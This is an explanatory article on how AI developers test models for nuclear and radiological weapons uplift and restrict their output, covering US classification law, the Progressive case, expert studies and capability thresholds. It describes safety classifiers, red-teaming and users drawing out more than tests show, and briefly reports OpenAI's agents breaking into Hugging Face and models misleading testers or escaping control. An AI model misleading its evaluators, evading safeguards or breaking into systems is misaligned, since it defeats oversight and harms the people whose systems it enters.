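# Testing AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge and restricting what they say about it

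## What makes nuclear weapons knowledge a special case

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers of large AI models test whether their models could help someone build a nuclear weapon or a radiological weapon, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. They also restrict what the models will write about either. Developers mostly treat this as part of a larger effort that also covers chemical and biological weapons, known together as CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Nuclear testing has its own difficulty because a tester has to compare a model's answers with weapons secrets to find out whether it reveals them, and US law keeps those secrets from the company.

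The law does this by restricting what people with the knowledge can share. Under the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, a present or former federal employee, contractor or nuclear licensee commits an offence by knowingly passing Restricted Data, the legal category for secret nuclear information, to anyone without authority to receive it. So a weapons scientist can't mark a model's answers for a company, or even confirm that one is right. The US Department of Energy (DOE) rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) forbid people with access to such information from confirming the accuracy of anything in the open literature that they suspect is secret, since others would then know which published claim to trust.

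Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says it does not assess the risk alone because the information is sensitive. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, Lackner and Kara (2025) observe that AI developers have discussed nuclear weapons less than biological ones, and suggest that the perceived need for nuclear expertise and classified access may be why. This explanation is a guess, though a reasonable one.

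### Public science, sensitive information and secret designs

Nuclear physics is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge serves peaceful and military ends. When certain heavy atoms split, they release energy and neutrons, which can split more atoms. A power station keeps this chain reaction steady to make heat, while a bomb lets it grow uncontrolled. Research reactors use it to produce the radioactive isotopes that hospitals need to scan patients and treat cancers. Students of any of these applications start from the same textbooks, so a reader can infer very little from a question's subject about why someone asked it.

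Harmless and dangerous nuclear knowledge differ mostly in their level of detail. The closest thing to a public guide to the difference is a pair of DOE lists in the Code of Federal Regulations, one of information presumed open and one of information presumed secret. The open list covers basic physics, chemistry and engineering, civilian power reactors, the general effects of nuclear weapons, health and safety information, and general descriptions of how plants produce nuclear material. The secret list covers detailed designs of nuclear explosives (including retired ones), the weaknesses of US weapons, the critical steps in producing nuclear material, and the behaviour of materials under conditions that matter mainly to weapon designers. Several subjects appear on both lists. Production processes, for instance, are open in general outline but secret in the details of their critical steps,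 and the civilian fuel cycle is open except for uranium enrichment technology. The DOE treats both lists as starting points and makes exceptions in both directions.

Some nuclear information is sensitive but unclassified. Congress gave the Department of Energy (DOE) power to stop the unauthorised spread of some of this material, which is officially called Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information. The U.S. Code (2018) lists it as the design of plants that produce or use nuclear material, the security measures that protect those plants and their material, and certain weapon information that the government has declassified. Documents containing it must be marked "not for public dissemination", with a warning of civil and criminal sanctions, according to a DOE leaflet. However, the prohibition concerns government information, according to FindLaw's copy of the regulation. It seems to place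 little restriction on a private person, or a private company's model, that works out something similar about a plant from public planning documents.

### Born secret

Government information ordinarily becomes classified when an official decides that it needs protection, but Restricted Data is classified by default. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines it as "all data concerning the design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", together with data on producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and on using that material to produce energy, except for whatever the government has declassified or removed from the category. Read literally, the definition once covered all of civilian reactor engineering, and reactor engineers can publish only because the government has declassified information in their field.

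Lawyers call this the "born secret" or "born classified" doctrine. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post from Princeton University, gives the strongest version, in which the information is classified as soon as it is created, regardless of who creates it or how they come by it. Even information that an undergraduate worked out unaided would be classified.

The DOE's own rules are milder. New information that fits the definition is presumed secret only until the Director of the DOE's Office of Classification decides whether to classify it. The Director has to weigh how widely known the information already is, whether it would help terrorists or a state seeking weapons, and how the public would benefit from having it. If significant doubt remains about the need for secrecy, the Director cannot classify the information. No one may use the category to hide a mistake or spare an agency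 embarrassment.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that a private person generates without a government contract. They must do so in writing, and the DOE must then publish a notice in the Federal Register, though the notice need not give details. This rule may conflict with the strong form of the "born secret" doctrine, under which such information is secret from the moment it is created. The rule's wording can be read to mean either that the signature only confirms that the information was already secret, or that the signature makes it secret, in which case the strong form is wrong for private people working without a government contract.

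Restricted Data also remains classified after an unauthorised release, although the DOE will consider declassifying it if the leak is authoritative enough. The DOE warns its staff that the open literature may contain information that is still classified. Because developers train language models on text from the open internet, they may already hold Restricted Data in their training sets. They have no way to find out, and nobody is free to tell them.

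As part of a general programme of deregulation, the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (May 2026) would have made all these rules expire after five years unless the Secretary extended them. The department withdrew the measure on July 9 after adverse comments, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), but a companion proposal with the same aim is still pending. The Act itself would remain in force either way.

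### Public facts that add up to a secret

Unclassified facts can also become classified when they are combined. The Code of Federal Regulations describes two ways this happens. In classification by association, two or more unclassified facts, put together in a specific way, produce a classified statement. In classification by compilation, a large number of unclassified pieces become worth protecting because of how someone selected or arranged them, or because the set is so complete. Reviewers never mark a compilation paragraph by paragraph, because no single paragraph contains the secret.

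This matters a good deal for language models because they routinely select, arrange and fill in information. A filter that checked a model's output one sentence at a time could pass every sentence of a compilation. A model trained without any classified documents could still combine unclassified information. Lackner and Kara report the same worry about civilian nuclear plants from meetings between AI developers and nuclear security experts in 2025. Regulators and courts have published far more about these plants than most people could absorb, and the experts generally saw the main risk in a model's ability to gather and process all of it quickly. Some of them pointed out that software could sift large amounts of data well before current models existed, so it remains uncertain how much of this is new.

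### The Progressive case

The government has tried to stop a private author from publishing such a compilation, and a court has ruled on the attempt. In February 1979, Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article on the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. Morland held no secret documents and maintained that everything in the article came from unclassified sources. His editors wanted to show that government secrecy gave the public a false sense of security.

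The editors sent the article to the DOE and asked it to verify the technical content. Officials replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Robert Warren (1979) first issued a temporary order against publication and then, on March 26, a preliminary injunction, which holds until a full trial. He described it as the first restraint of its kind on a publication in the country's history. American courts regard such an order, called a prior restraint, as the most serious interference with free speech because it prevents publication instead of punishing it afterwards.

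The government's central argument was that it could censor information from the public domain if, once drawn together, the information threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. The defendants answered that any diligent person could find the same material, and that conjecture about harm could not justify censorship in peacetime. Warren sided with the government, though with evident discomfort. He thought that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, and that building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base as well as knowledge. But he thought the article might let a medium-sized country move faster and avoid some unproductive approaches. He also gave weight to the skill needed to synthesize information, and recalled that the physicist G. I. Taylor had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. He decided the case on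 the "disparity of risk", because a wrong decision against the magazine would infringe a right that a later court could restore, while a wrong decision against the government might help cause a nuclear war.

Warren found that the article contained concepts that were not in the public realm, and he relied on that finding as well as on the article's synthesis of public facts. The case is therefore weaker evidence than people often assume when they cite it as proof that a compilation of public facts can be a nuclear secret. A court would face a harder question than Warren did if every concept in an article were demonstrably public.

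The case also never reached a final judgment. The restraint lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The government dropped the suit that September, after similar information had appeared in print elsewhere, and no appeals court ruled on it. *U.S. v. The Progressive*, an encyclopedia entry, concludes that the government won at first but lost the legal fight overall. *Restricted Data*, another reference article, describes the case as the only court test of the DOE's authority to restrain private speech in this way and calls the result inconclusive.

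### What the law implies for a model's output

The legal definition of Restricted Data depends on what the data concern and makes no exception for data produced with software. The DOE's rules apply to any person, including a corporation, who generates information that might be Restricted Data, whether in electronic text or on paper. Anyone who generates such information and intends to release it publicly must have the DOE review it first. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, disclosing Restricted Data with reason to believe that the disclosure will injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign nation carries up to ten years in prison. Disclosing it with intent to cause either result carries a sentence of up to life. Both penalties apply even if the person obtained the information lawfully.

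How any of this applies to a chatbot is so far a matter of opinion. A model is not a person on the DOE's list, so someone would have to decide whether the company "communicates" what its model writes for a user, or whether the user generates it by asking. Zhang and Henderson expect the law to apply to the company. They think a model that gives instructions for a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, with a "high chance" of liability even if the model pieced the answer together from public sources.

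They go further with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that training produces) for anyone to run and alter. If people can extract the information from the published weights, the weights themselves might be born secret. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers and filters the answers, perhaps only an unfiltered answer would be born secret.

This argument is weakest on the state of mind that the offence requires. Officials had told *The Progressive*'s editors, by telephone and then in person, that the manuscript contained Restricted Data. A developer whose model answers a question has had no such warning. Zhang and Henderson reply that Warren more or less assumed the "reason to believe" once he had found the information harmful, and that AI companies have published warnings about this risk, which a prosecutor could quote. If they are right, a company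 that is candid about its models' dangers strengthens the case against itself, which is a bad incentive. Their "high chance" still rests on one preliminary ruling from a trial court, which they describe as not binding, and they do not address whether the Secretary of Energy must sign something first.

Free speech is the other uncertainty. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects the text that language models generate, though probably not the weights, and that restricting the release of an open model would be a prior restraint. Such a restriction could still be possible, since Warren accepted that the First Amendment applied and issued his injunction anyway. But the government would have to justify it to a judge, and the outcome would depend on how dangerous the particular text was.

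In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for mass casualties from CBRN weapons that their models helped create, but the governor vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act may leave states no room to regulate the nuclear part of such harms, because it contains no clause that preserves state law.

Companies routinely face the same problem when they write their own tests. Suppose a developer hires physicists to write hard questions about weapons, with correct answers. The answer key is a selection of facts, arranged by subject and as complete as the physicists can make it, which is close to the definition of a compilation. The better the test measures what a weapon-builder would need to know, the more likely it is to be Restricted Data. Only the DOE can decide whether it is, and physicists who had access to secrets in an earlier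 career must submit the material for review before anyone else sees it. A test limited to textbook physics avoids these problems, but it mainly measures whether the model knows that physics.

### The NNSA, and the vocabulary of testing

A single US government agency can have access to both nuclear weapons secrets and an AI model's answers. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy (DOE), maintains the country's nuclear weapons and works to stop other states and groups from acquiring them. Much of the expertise is at the DOE's national laboratories, including Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, where contractor employees with security clearances do the scientific work on the weapons. According to *AI*, a DOE page on the department's national security work, the NNSA also leads the government's testing of advanced AI models for nuclear and radiological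 risk.

Such a test is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. It can be a simple list of questions with known answers, or it can be red-teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful output from the model and change their approach as they go. Both are ultimately meant to measure uplift, which is how much the model adds to a person's ability to cause harm beyond what that person could do with a library and a search engine. A model can recite a great deal of nuclear physics and provide no uplift if the person could have found it as easily elsewhere, or if lack of knowledge was never the obstacle. For nuclear weapons, the scarcity of the material is a large part of the obstacle.

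Developers limit what a model gives out partly by training it to refuse and partly with classifiers. A classifier is a separate AI system that labels content, here as concerning or benign, and Anthropic compares it to an email spam filter. Because nuclear science is dual-use, errors in either direction are serious. A classifier that is too strict turns away a student with nuclear engineering coursework, and one that is too lax may help somebody who wants to build a weapon. Outsiders learn most of what they know about these tests and safeguards from the system card, a report the developer publishes with a model. Since nuclear weapons testing of models is partly secret, the card may report the conclusion without the questions or the model's answers.

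## Whether an AI model could help someone build a nuclear weapon

A language model can give a would-be weapon builder information, calculations and computer code, but not plutonium or enriched uranium. How much it could help therefore depends on what the builder already has, which differs greatly between a government with its own reactors and physicists and one person with a laptop.

### The barriers to a weapon

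Building a nuclear weapon takes fissile material, facilities, expertise, money and secrecy, and the material is the hardest to get. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study of how AI might affect the spread of weapons of mass destruction, ranks nuclear weapons as the most difficult to acquire, mainly because making the material takes vast resources and infrastructure. A state can build plants to produce it, but a group with no territory would have to steal it or buy it from someone who had stolen it.

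Producing the nuclear material for a weapon requires expensive facilities. A US government study from the 1960s estimated that the reactor and processing plants a small country would need typically cost $60 million in 1960s dollars, plus about $10 million a year to run, including salaries for several hundred people. Producing the material was the largest expense, far greater than design work.

Expertise includes tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people acquire by doing a job, often beside someone who already does it well. A machinist or a chemist has a great deal of it and could not write most of it down. An AI model learns mainly from what people have written, so much of the argument about AI and nuclear weapons is about how far a model can replace tacit knowledge.

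Secrecy matters because other governments will try to stop a weapons programme that they discover. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit declared civilian plants, and intelligence agencies watch for undeclared ones. Both focus on the production of nuclear material, because it usually needs large plants or gives off detectable emissions. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025), this monitoring kept the odds of an undetected programme low for most of the period since the Cold War. But inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret programme, which came to light in 1991.

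### What a model could ease, and for whom

Bajema and Zarka spent a year collecting expert opinion on these questions, with funding from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the US Department of Defense. They reviewed the literature, interviewed specialists, surveyed experts on each type of weapon, and then held a workshop on plausible developments over the next five to ten years. They summarise the nuclear result as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". AI could make parts of a weapons programme faster or cheaper for someone able to run one, but the experts did not expect it to give anyone else that ability.

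On this view, states with money and technical staff gain the most. They can train specialised models on their own secret data, which no public chatbot has, and use them to shorten research or make production more efficient. Helping such capable states is sometimes called raising the ceiling, to distinguish it from uplift to novices. The experts expected even these gains to be modest. Weapons programmes solved many of the hard problems decades ago by ordinary methods, and a government might reasonably prefer those to an unproven one. Bajema and Zarka conclude that AI does not significantly reduce the overall cost and risk of a nuclear weapons programme.

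A terrorist group would probably have to rely on publicly available models. These could help it find and understand published information more quickly, but the group would still need equipment, practical skill and, above all, weapons-usable material. It would also need enough expertise to notice when the model was wrong. Many of the experts said that someone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't put the answers into practice. An individual would be even less capable than a group, because a model that supplied all the written expertise would still leave that person without weapons-usable material, a plant, colleagues or funds.

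The study also criticises other risk assessments for ignoring intent. Few groups have both wanted a weapon of mass destruction and been able to make one, and conventional weapons are much easier to obtain and control. A more capable model does not change what a group wants, although it might change what the group thinks is worth attempting.

All of this is expert judgement, since nobody has run an experiment on it. The point about unreliable answers is probably the most outdated, because models have improved a good deal since September 2025. Bajema and Zarka say their assessment could change quickly, particularly if AI is combined with robotics that can do hands-on work, or if models match human knowledge in every field. Their point about material doesn't depend on how good the models are.

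Allison and Herzog are more worried, mostly about states. They argue that language models may soon replace some of the skilled people a government has traditionally needed to design a weapon and hide the work. A country that once gave up on building a weapon because it was too complicated might then reconsider. They add that commercial incentives speed this up, because companies compete to sell models that are good at mathematics, coding and science, and these skills carry over to weapons work.

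To show what is at stake they build a simple model of the contest between hiding and finding. Its central quantity is the Relative Advantage Index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

Here P(t) is a state's ability to evade detection at time t, and D(t) is the ability of inspectors and intelligence agencies to detect it. Allison and Herzog set P at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30, which favours the detectors. They model P as a logistic curve, which climbs steeply before it levels off, because commercial AI has been improving quickly. They have D rise in occasional steps because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis, such as the discovery in Iraq. If P overtakes D, the index turns positive and a secret programme becomes more likely to succeed.

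Allison and Herzog assumed starting values that reflect a consensus that detectors are currently ahead, and they present the index as an aid to thinking, not a forecast. It shows that a fast, steady improvement can overtake a slow, uneven one. The result depends almost entirely on whether AI makes concealment easier at the assumed rate, which the index can't establish.

Another scholar, Montgomery, objects that states would struggle to absorb AI into nuclear programmes, as they did with earlier technologies that demanded a lot of tacit knowledge. Allison and Herzog reply that commercial AI is so widespread that most states will already have people who use it well, much as Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists became the core of its military drone operations. This is a good answer about skill in using AI, but it is less convincing about skill in handling nuclear material, which no commercial product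 teaches.

### The Nth Country Experiment

The best-known evidence on whether knowledge is a barrier predates language models by decades. In the early 1960s American officials worried about the "Nth country", the next state to acquire nuclear weapons. In spring 1964 the laboratory in Livermore, California, now called Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, hired two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to find out how far such a country could get without access to secrets. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. All three had recently finished doctorates.

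The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified government documents, has collected the records the government has released about the project. The physicists had to design on paper a "credible nuclear weapon" powerful enough to give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations". They could use only open literature, unclassified technical help and computer time. They still held security clearances, because any design they produced would be Restricted Data as soon as it existed.

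To avoid accidentally showing the physicists which approach was right, the laboratory let them communicate with their supervising committee only in writing. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's report, later explained that this was to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

The project was meant to last one year but took three, and about three person-years of work. In April 1967 the physicists put their final design through a "hypothetical test". They believed the design was credible without a real test. Dobson and Selden then spent over a year briefing the CIA, the State Department, the weapons laboratories and others. A State Department announcement of one briefing said they had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design", and Frank told audiences the experiment was a success. Decades later, Dobson recalled Frank saying privately that the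 device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

The historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that anyone outside the government can know whether the design would have worked. *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes a critique by two Livermore scientists that is attached to the project's report. Most of it is blacked out, but in the surviving sentences the critics say that some of the physicists' figures differed from the laboratory's own calculations, which used computer codes the physicists did not have. The critics also thought the physicists' confidence in the expected explosive power was unwarranted. Wellerstein's hunch is that the explosion, if there had been one at all, would have been much smaller than the designers expected.

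The documents that the Archive published in 2025 weaken his argument somewhat. In 2012 he could say that nothing in the main report implied that anyone except the physicists expected the design to work, but the briefing records now show that Frank and the State Department both called it a success. The government has removed all the technical support for both statements. The physicists probably got most of the way to a plausible design, but the public cannot check how far they got.

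Even a complete success would have shown only that the physicists could design a weapon on paper, because they assumed that their imaginary country had the laboratories, factories and nuclear material to build it. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done the same. The laboratory selected its staff strictly and its postdoctoral researchers more strictly still, and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Frank also thought that even stolen official blueprints would transfer less understanding than most people imagined.

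If three capable people could produce a credible design from a 1960s library, as in the experiment, then lack of design knowledge was not what kept most countries from having a bomb, and a model that offers such knowledge removes a fairly low barrier. Any state that can afford the reactor can probably find the physicists. However, an actor who has no such physicists might find a model useful as a substitute for them. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2024), a research institute in California, suggested asking whether a model plays a new role of this kind or merely repackages what is already online, and whether it can pass on tacit knowledge. The experiment can't answer either question, because the physicists spent three years reading, selecting and calculating, and nobody knows how much of that work a present-day model could reliably do for someone less able.

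When government reviewers released the report, they withheld the list of publications that the physicists had consulted, although every one was public and unclassified. The reviewers evidently still think the selection is valuable. A reader could use the list to find the useful parts of a huge literature, and language models are good at this kind of sorting.

### Two reports from the same workshops

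AI companies have approached the question by looking at nuclear material and facilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most advanced AI models, ran a series of workshops in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a non-governmental organisation. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) summarises the workshops. The VCDNP published its own account, by Lackner and Kara, a month earlier, in December 2025.

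Nuclear security experts at the workshops consistently said the two gravest outcomes were theft of nuclear material in a form and quantity usable in a weapon, and sabotage of a nuclear facility that severely harmed people and the environment. The Forum concludes that an attacker's main bottleneck is getting high-quality material, and that a lack of dangerous knowledge is a lesser obstacle. It expects AI mainly to speed up existing threats, for example by helping an attacker plan, rather than create new ones.

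Lackner and Kara also see nuclear material as the bottleneck, though their argument is slightly different. They think a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond any group that is not a state, but that a group might be able to build a crude device using information that is already public. Guarding the material is then the main defence. If the public information is already sufficient, stopping chatbots from repeating it provides little protection.

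The workshop organisers studied the security of civilian materials and facilities because this did not require classified information. They did not examine how much a model could help with weapon design, which limits what anyone can conclude from the workshops about weapons knowledge. The finding that material matters most is based on general expertise in nuclear security, which is good evidence, but not on a comparison between help with design and help with obtaining material.

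The Forum's other main finding is that developers struggle to decide what to test for in nuclear security and what result should alarm them. In biology or chemistry, they can often point to specific knowledge that is dangerous in itself. The Forum reports that this is difficult for nuclear security because many of the risks come from someone getting past the protection around a plant, and much of the relevant information would look ordinary in any other setting. The most useful details about real threats and weaknesses are also secret.

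Lackner and Kara divide an attack into choosing a target, planning, and carrying it out. They report general agreement that AI would help most with the first two stages, where an attacker gathers and processes information. At the highest-risk facilities, attackers would probably still have to get inside.

The two accounts differ most over who should act. The Forum suggests that testing and strengthening the protection of nuclear sites may be a better focus than the capabilities of AI models, and is unsure which industry is best placed to introduce further measures. Lackner and Kara are more definite. They want developers to stop their models from reconstructing non-public information about facilities, but expect most of the responsibility to fall on the nuclear security community. Both conclusions suit AI companies, and the Forum paid for the workshops behind both. Still, Lackner and Kara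 have a good independent reason for theirs. Nuclear plants can't rely on every AI company to restrict its models, because some developers may never add safeguards and a malicious user can easily disable those on a model whose weights are public.

Other recent work tends to rank nuclear risk below chemical, biological and cyber risks. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly*, cite an international safety report's finding that several leading developers had added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. In September 2026 the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* listed cyber, biological and chemical attacks, but not nuclear ones, as those that developers and government institutes now treat as a credible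 concern.

### Could a model acquire the capability by itself?

Some critics go further and argue that chatbots have no nuclear secrets for safeguards to protect. Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. The institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon* summarises her view that Anthropic's promise is "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, a classifier that stops it from revealing them is pointless. She considers the assumption that nuclear capability will emerge in a model without further training for the purpose to be unsubstantiated.

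Anthropic replies that safeguards should be in place before the risk arrives. Its *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* says that as models become more capable, the company needs to watch whether they can provide dangerous technical knowledge. This does not really contradict Khlaaf. Anthropic makes a claim about what future models might do, and she asks for evidence that they will, so both could be right about the present.

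The Nth Country Experiment shows a weakness in her argument about training data. Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden had no access to nuclear secrets either, yet the government classified what they produced. A capable reader of the open literature can therefore produce something sensitive without access to secrets. The training data may also contain leaked secrets.

Her point about emergence is stronger. A chatbot is not the same as three excellent physicists working for three years, and someone would have to test a model to show that it has acquired a similar ability. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2025) reported an informal test in which Wellerstein asked chatbots to draw historical nuclear weapons and received garbled pictures, even though Wikipedia has generally accurate diagrams. The blog's provisional answer to whether AI could help build a bomb was "Definitely not." This is weak evidence,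 because drawing a labelled diagram is a different skill from reasoning about physics, and the models are now more than a year old.

Models' abilities in 2026 support different sides of the debate depending on the task. The clearest public evidence concerns cyber skills. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because, according to Herzog and colleagues, it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in software. This supports Anthropic's general attitude, since a dangerous capability did arrive and the company had to respond quickly. But software suits models unusually well, because there is an enormous amount of public code to learn from and a program that doesn't work usually fails at once. Nuclear weapons data are mostly secret, and a weapon design gives no such feedback.

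Cyber skills are more directly relevant to the theft and sabotage that worried the workshop experts, because nuclear plants use computers. Lackner and Kara note that a model's ability to write code might help an attacker interfere with a plant's security systems or gather sensitive information. Plants try to limit this risk by disconnecting critical controls from outside networks. Khlaaf is also sceptical about how much the recent incidents prove. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The AI Now Institute's *Related Press* page quotes her as saying that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped them well before they reached the company's data. If she is right, a well-defended nuclear plant should be a much harder target, though not every plant is well defended.

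Allison and Herzog thought in 2025 that models were already showing specialised skills in physics and engineering that had once belonged only to human experts, though these skills were often narrow and less reliable than a researcher's. Better models weaken the claim that they can only repeat their training data, but they don't solve a problem that Wellerstein raises about any design made from first principles. American and Soviet designers trusted their weapons because they had adjusted their calculations against thousands of real nuclear explosions. A model without those results could perhaps match the Livermore physicists, but like them it could not confirm its design.

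Khlaaf is right that nobody has published evidence of a model with real nuclear weapons capability, but Anthropic has a reasonable case for preparing anyway, provided that the preparation costs little and does little harm to legitimate users. Khlaaf told Bloomberg in September 2026, when discussing the claim that AI might kill everyone, that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. That standard is hard to apply to nuclear capability, and the dispute is hard to take further in public, because governments keep secret the results that would prove or disprove such a capability.

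### Radiological weapons

A radiological weapon needs no chain reaction, so its maker doesn't have to obtain plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is the largest barrier to building a nuclear weapon. Hospitals and factories use radioactive sources, and far more sites hold these than hold weapons-usable material. The maker also needs less expertise and money. The likely damage is smaller than from a nuclear weapon, and consists mainly of contamination, disruption and fear.

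A model could therefore help less or more than in the nuclear case. It has less difficult knowledge to supply, but someone it helped would face fewer other obstacles. Public research has hardly examined which effect is greater. Lackner and Kara mention that the question of whether AI helps an attacker defeat a site's security also applies to sites with high-activity radioactive sources, but they left these out to keep their study manageable. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* does cover radiological threats. It releases material only after experts have reviewed it, because a publication about these threats could itself give people ideas.

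Sabotaging a nuclear plant is the other way to cause a radiological disaster. The attacker doesn't have to acquire radioactive material, because it is already at the plant, but has to overcome heavy security and the systems that prevent a release. The consequences could also be far worse than those of a stolen hospital source. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 still has significant radiation effects nearly forty years later. A developer that tested its model only on weapons physics would learn little about either danger, since both depend mostly on how well particular sites protect their radioactive material.

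## The thresholds and rules that developers set for nuclear help

Several AI companies publish safety policies that set in advance how much dangerous help from a model would be too much. In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic both set such limits for chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear weapons together. By 2026, their weapons thresholds named only chemical and biological weapons, although both companies still had some safeguards against nuclear misuse.

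### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company's policy requires it to add stronger safeguards. Anthropic (2026) describes this as an "if-then" commitment. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must protect it better against misuse and theft of its weights. To apply the rule, the company needs a description of the ability, a way to test for it, and a safeguard to add if a model has it.

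OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a typical threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the help counts only if it goes beyond what that person could do with the tools available in 2021. Because uplift is measured from a fixed date, the bar does not rise as older models become part of everyday life. OpenAI may not release a High model until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The next level, "Critical", covers abilities that open up a new kind of threat, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

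OpenAI first runs automated tests, having decided beforehand what score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. It can follow these with slower work, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. The testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, since refusals would hide what it can do. OpenAI still treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, because users may later find ways to get more out of the same model.

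OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, considers all the evidence, not just a test score, and makes a recommendation that the company's leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and judges the result.

Anthropic found it harder than it had expected to judge whether a model has passed a threshold. Its models have sometimes clearly come close, but no one could be sure that they had passed. In biology, they now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but these tests are not enough to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended. When it is unsure whether a model has passed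 a threshold, Anthropic introduces the safeguards anyway. OpenAI has done the same with models that it could not confidently place below a threshold.

This precaution would work badly for nuclear weapons. A company without access to weapons secrets can rarely rule out that its model has worked some of them out, and it can't run a nuclear version of the laboratory trial. If it treated every model it was unsure about as dangerous, nearly every capable model would cross the threshold, regardless of what it could actually do.

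Each company also writes its own thresholds. Google DeepMind adopted a framework broadly like Anthropic's within months, and Meta has one too, but readers cannot infer what other developers have promised about nuclear weapons from how OpenAI or Anthropic treats them.

### OpenAI's first framework covered all of CBRN

OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion, and models acting on their own. It graded each from low to critical. For CBRN the grades were roughly as follows:

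- **Low:** the model is about as useful as a textbook or a search engine.
- **Medium:** it gives existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat.
- **High:** it gives such help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field, or enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat.
- **Critical:** it enables anyone at all to create a known threat, enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole engineering process with suitable equipment and no human help.

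OpenAI could release a model only if its grade with safeguards in place was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if the grade was high or lower. A model that could guide a physics undergraduate to a nuclear weapon would have been graded high, so OpenAI could not have released it until safeguards lowered the grade.

The scale was evidently written with biology in mind. Its example of basic training was an introductory biology course, and its example of a highly dangerous threat was a new germ as bad as those in the most serious class used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The same document described wider access as especially worrying for biological and chemical weapons, whose material requirements "are not as onerous". Nuclear experts emphasise the same difference.

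OpenAI gave each model a single CBRN grade covering four kinds of weapon, so a medium grade could reflect the model's biology results alone. An outsider could not tell how the model had done on nuclear questions or how thoroughly anyone had tested it on them. OpenAI called its levels speculative and expected to refine them.

### Nuclear risk becomes a research category

OpenAI replaced this version on April 15, 2025. The new one, described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), divides dangerous abilities into tracked categories, for which OpenAI has mature tests and continuing safeguards, and research categories, for which it is still working out what the danger is and how to measure it. The tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. "Nuclear and Radiological" became a research category, along with several abilities that might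 let a model escape human control or mislead its testers.

OpenAI tracks an ability if the risk meets five criteria, which it based partly on Meta's framework:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable route from the model's ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or borrow tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
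- **Net new:** people could not already cause it on that scale, at that cost or with those resources, using the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm is immediate, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it once it has begun.

OpenAI does not say which of these criteria nuclear weapons fail to meet. It argues that the basics of weapon design are public, but that the expertise needed to make a working weapon is extensive and classified. It says a builder would also face physical barriers, such as the need to obtain fissile material and specialised equipment. It concludes that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context".

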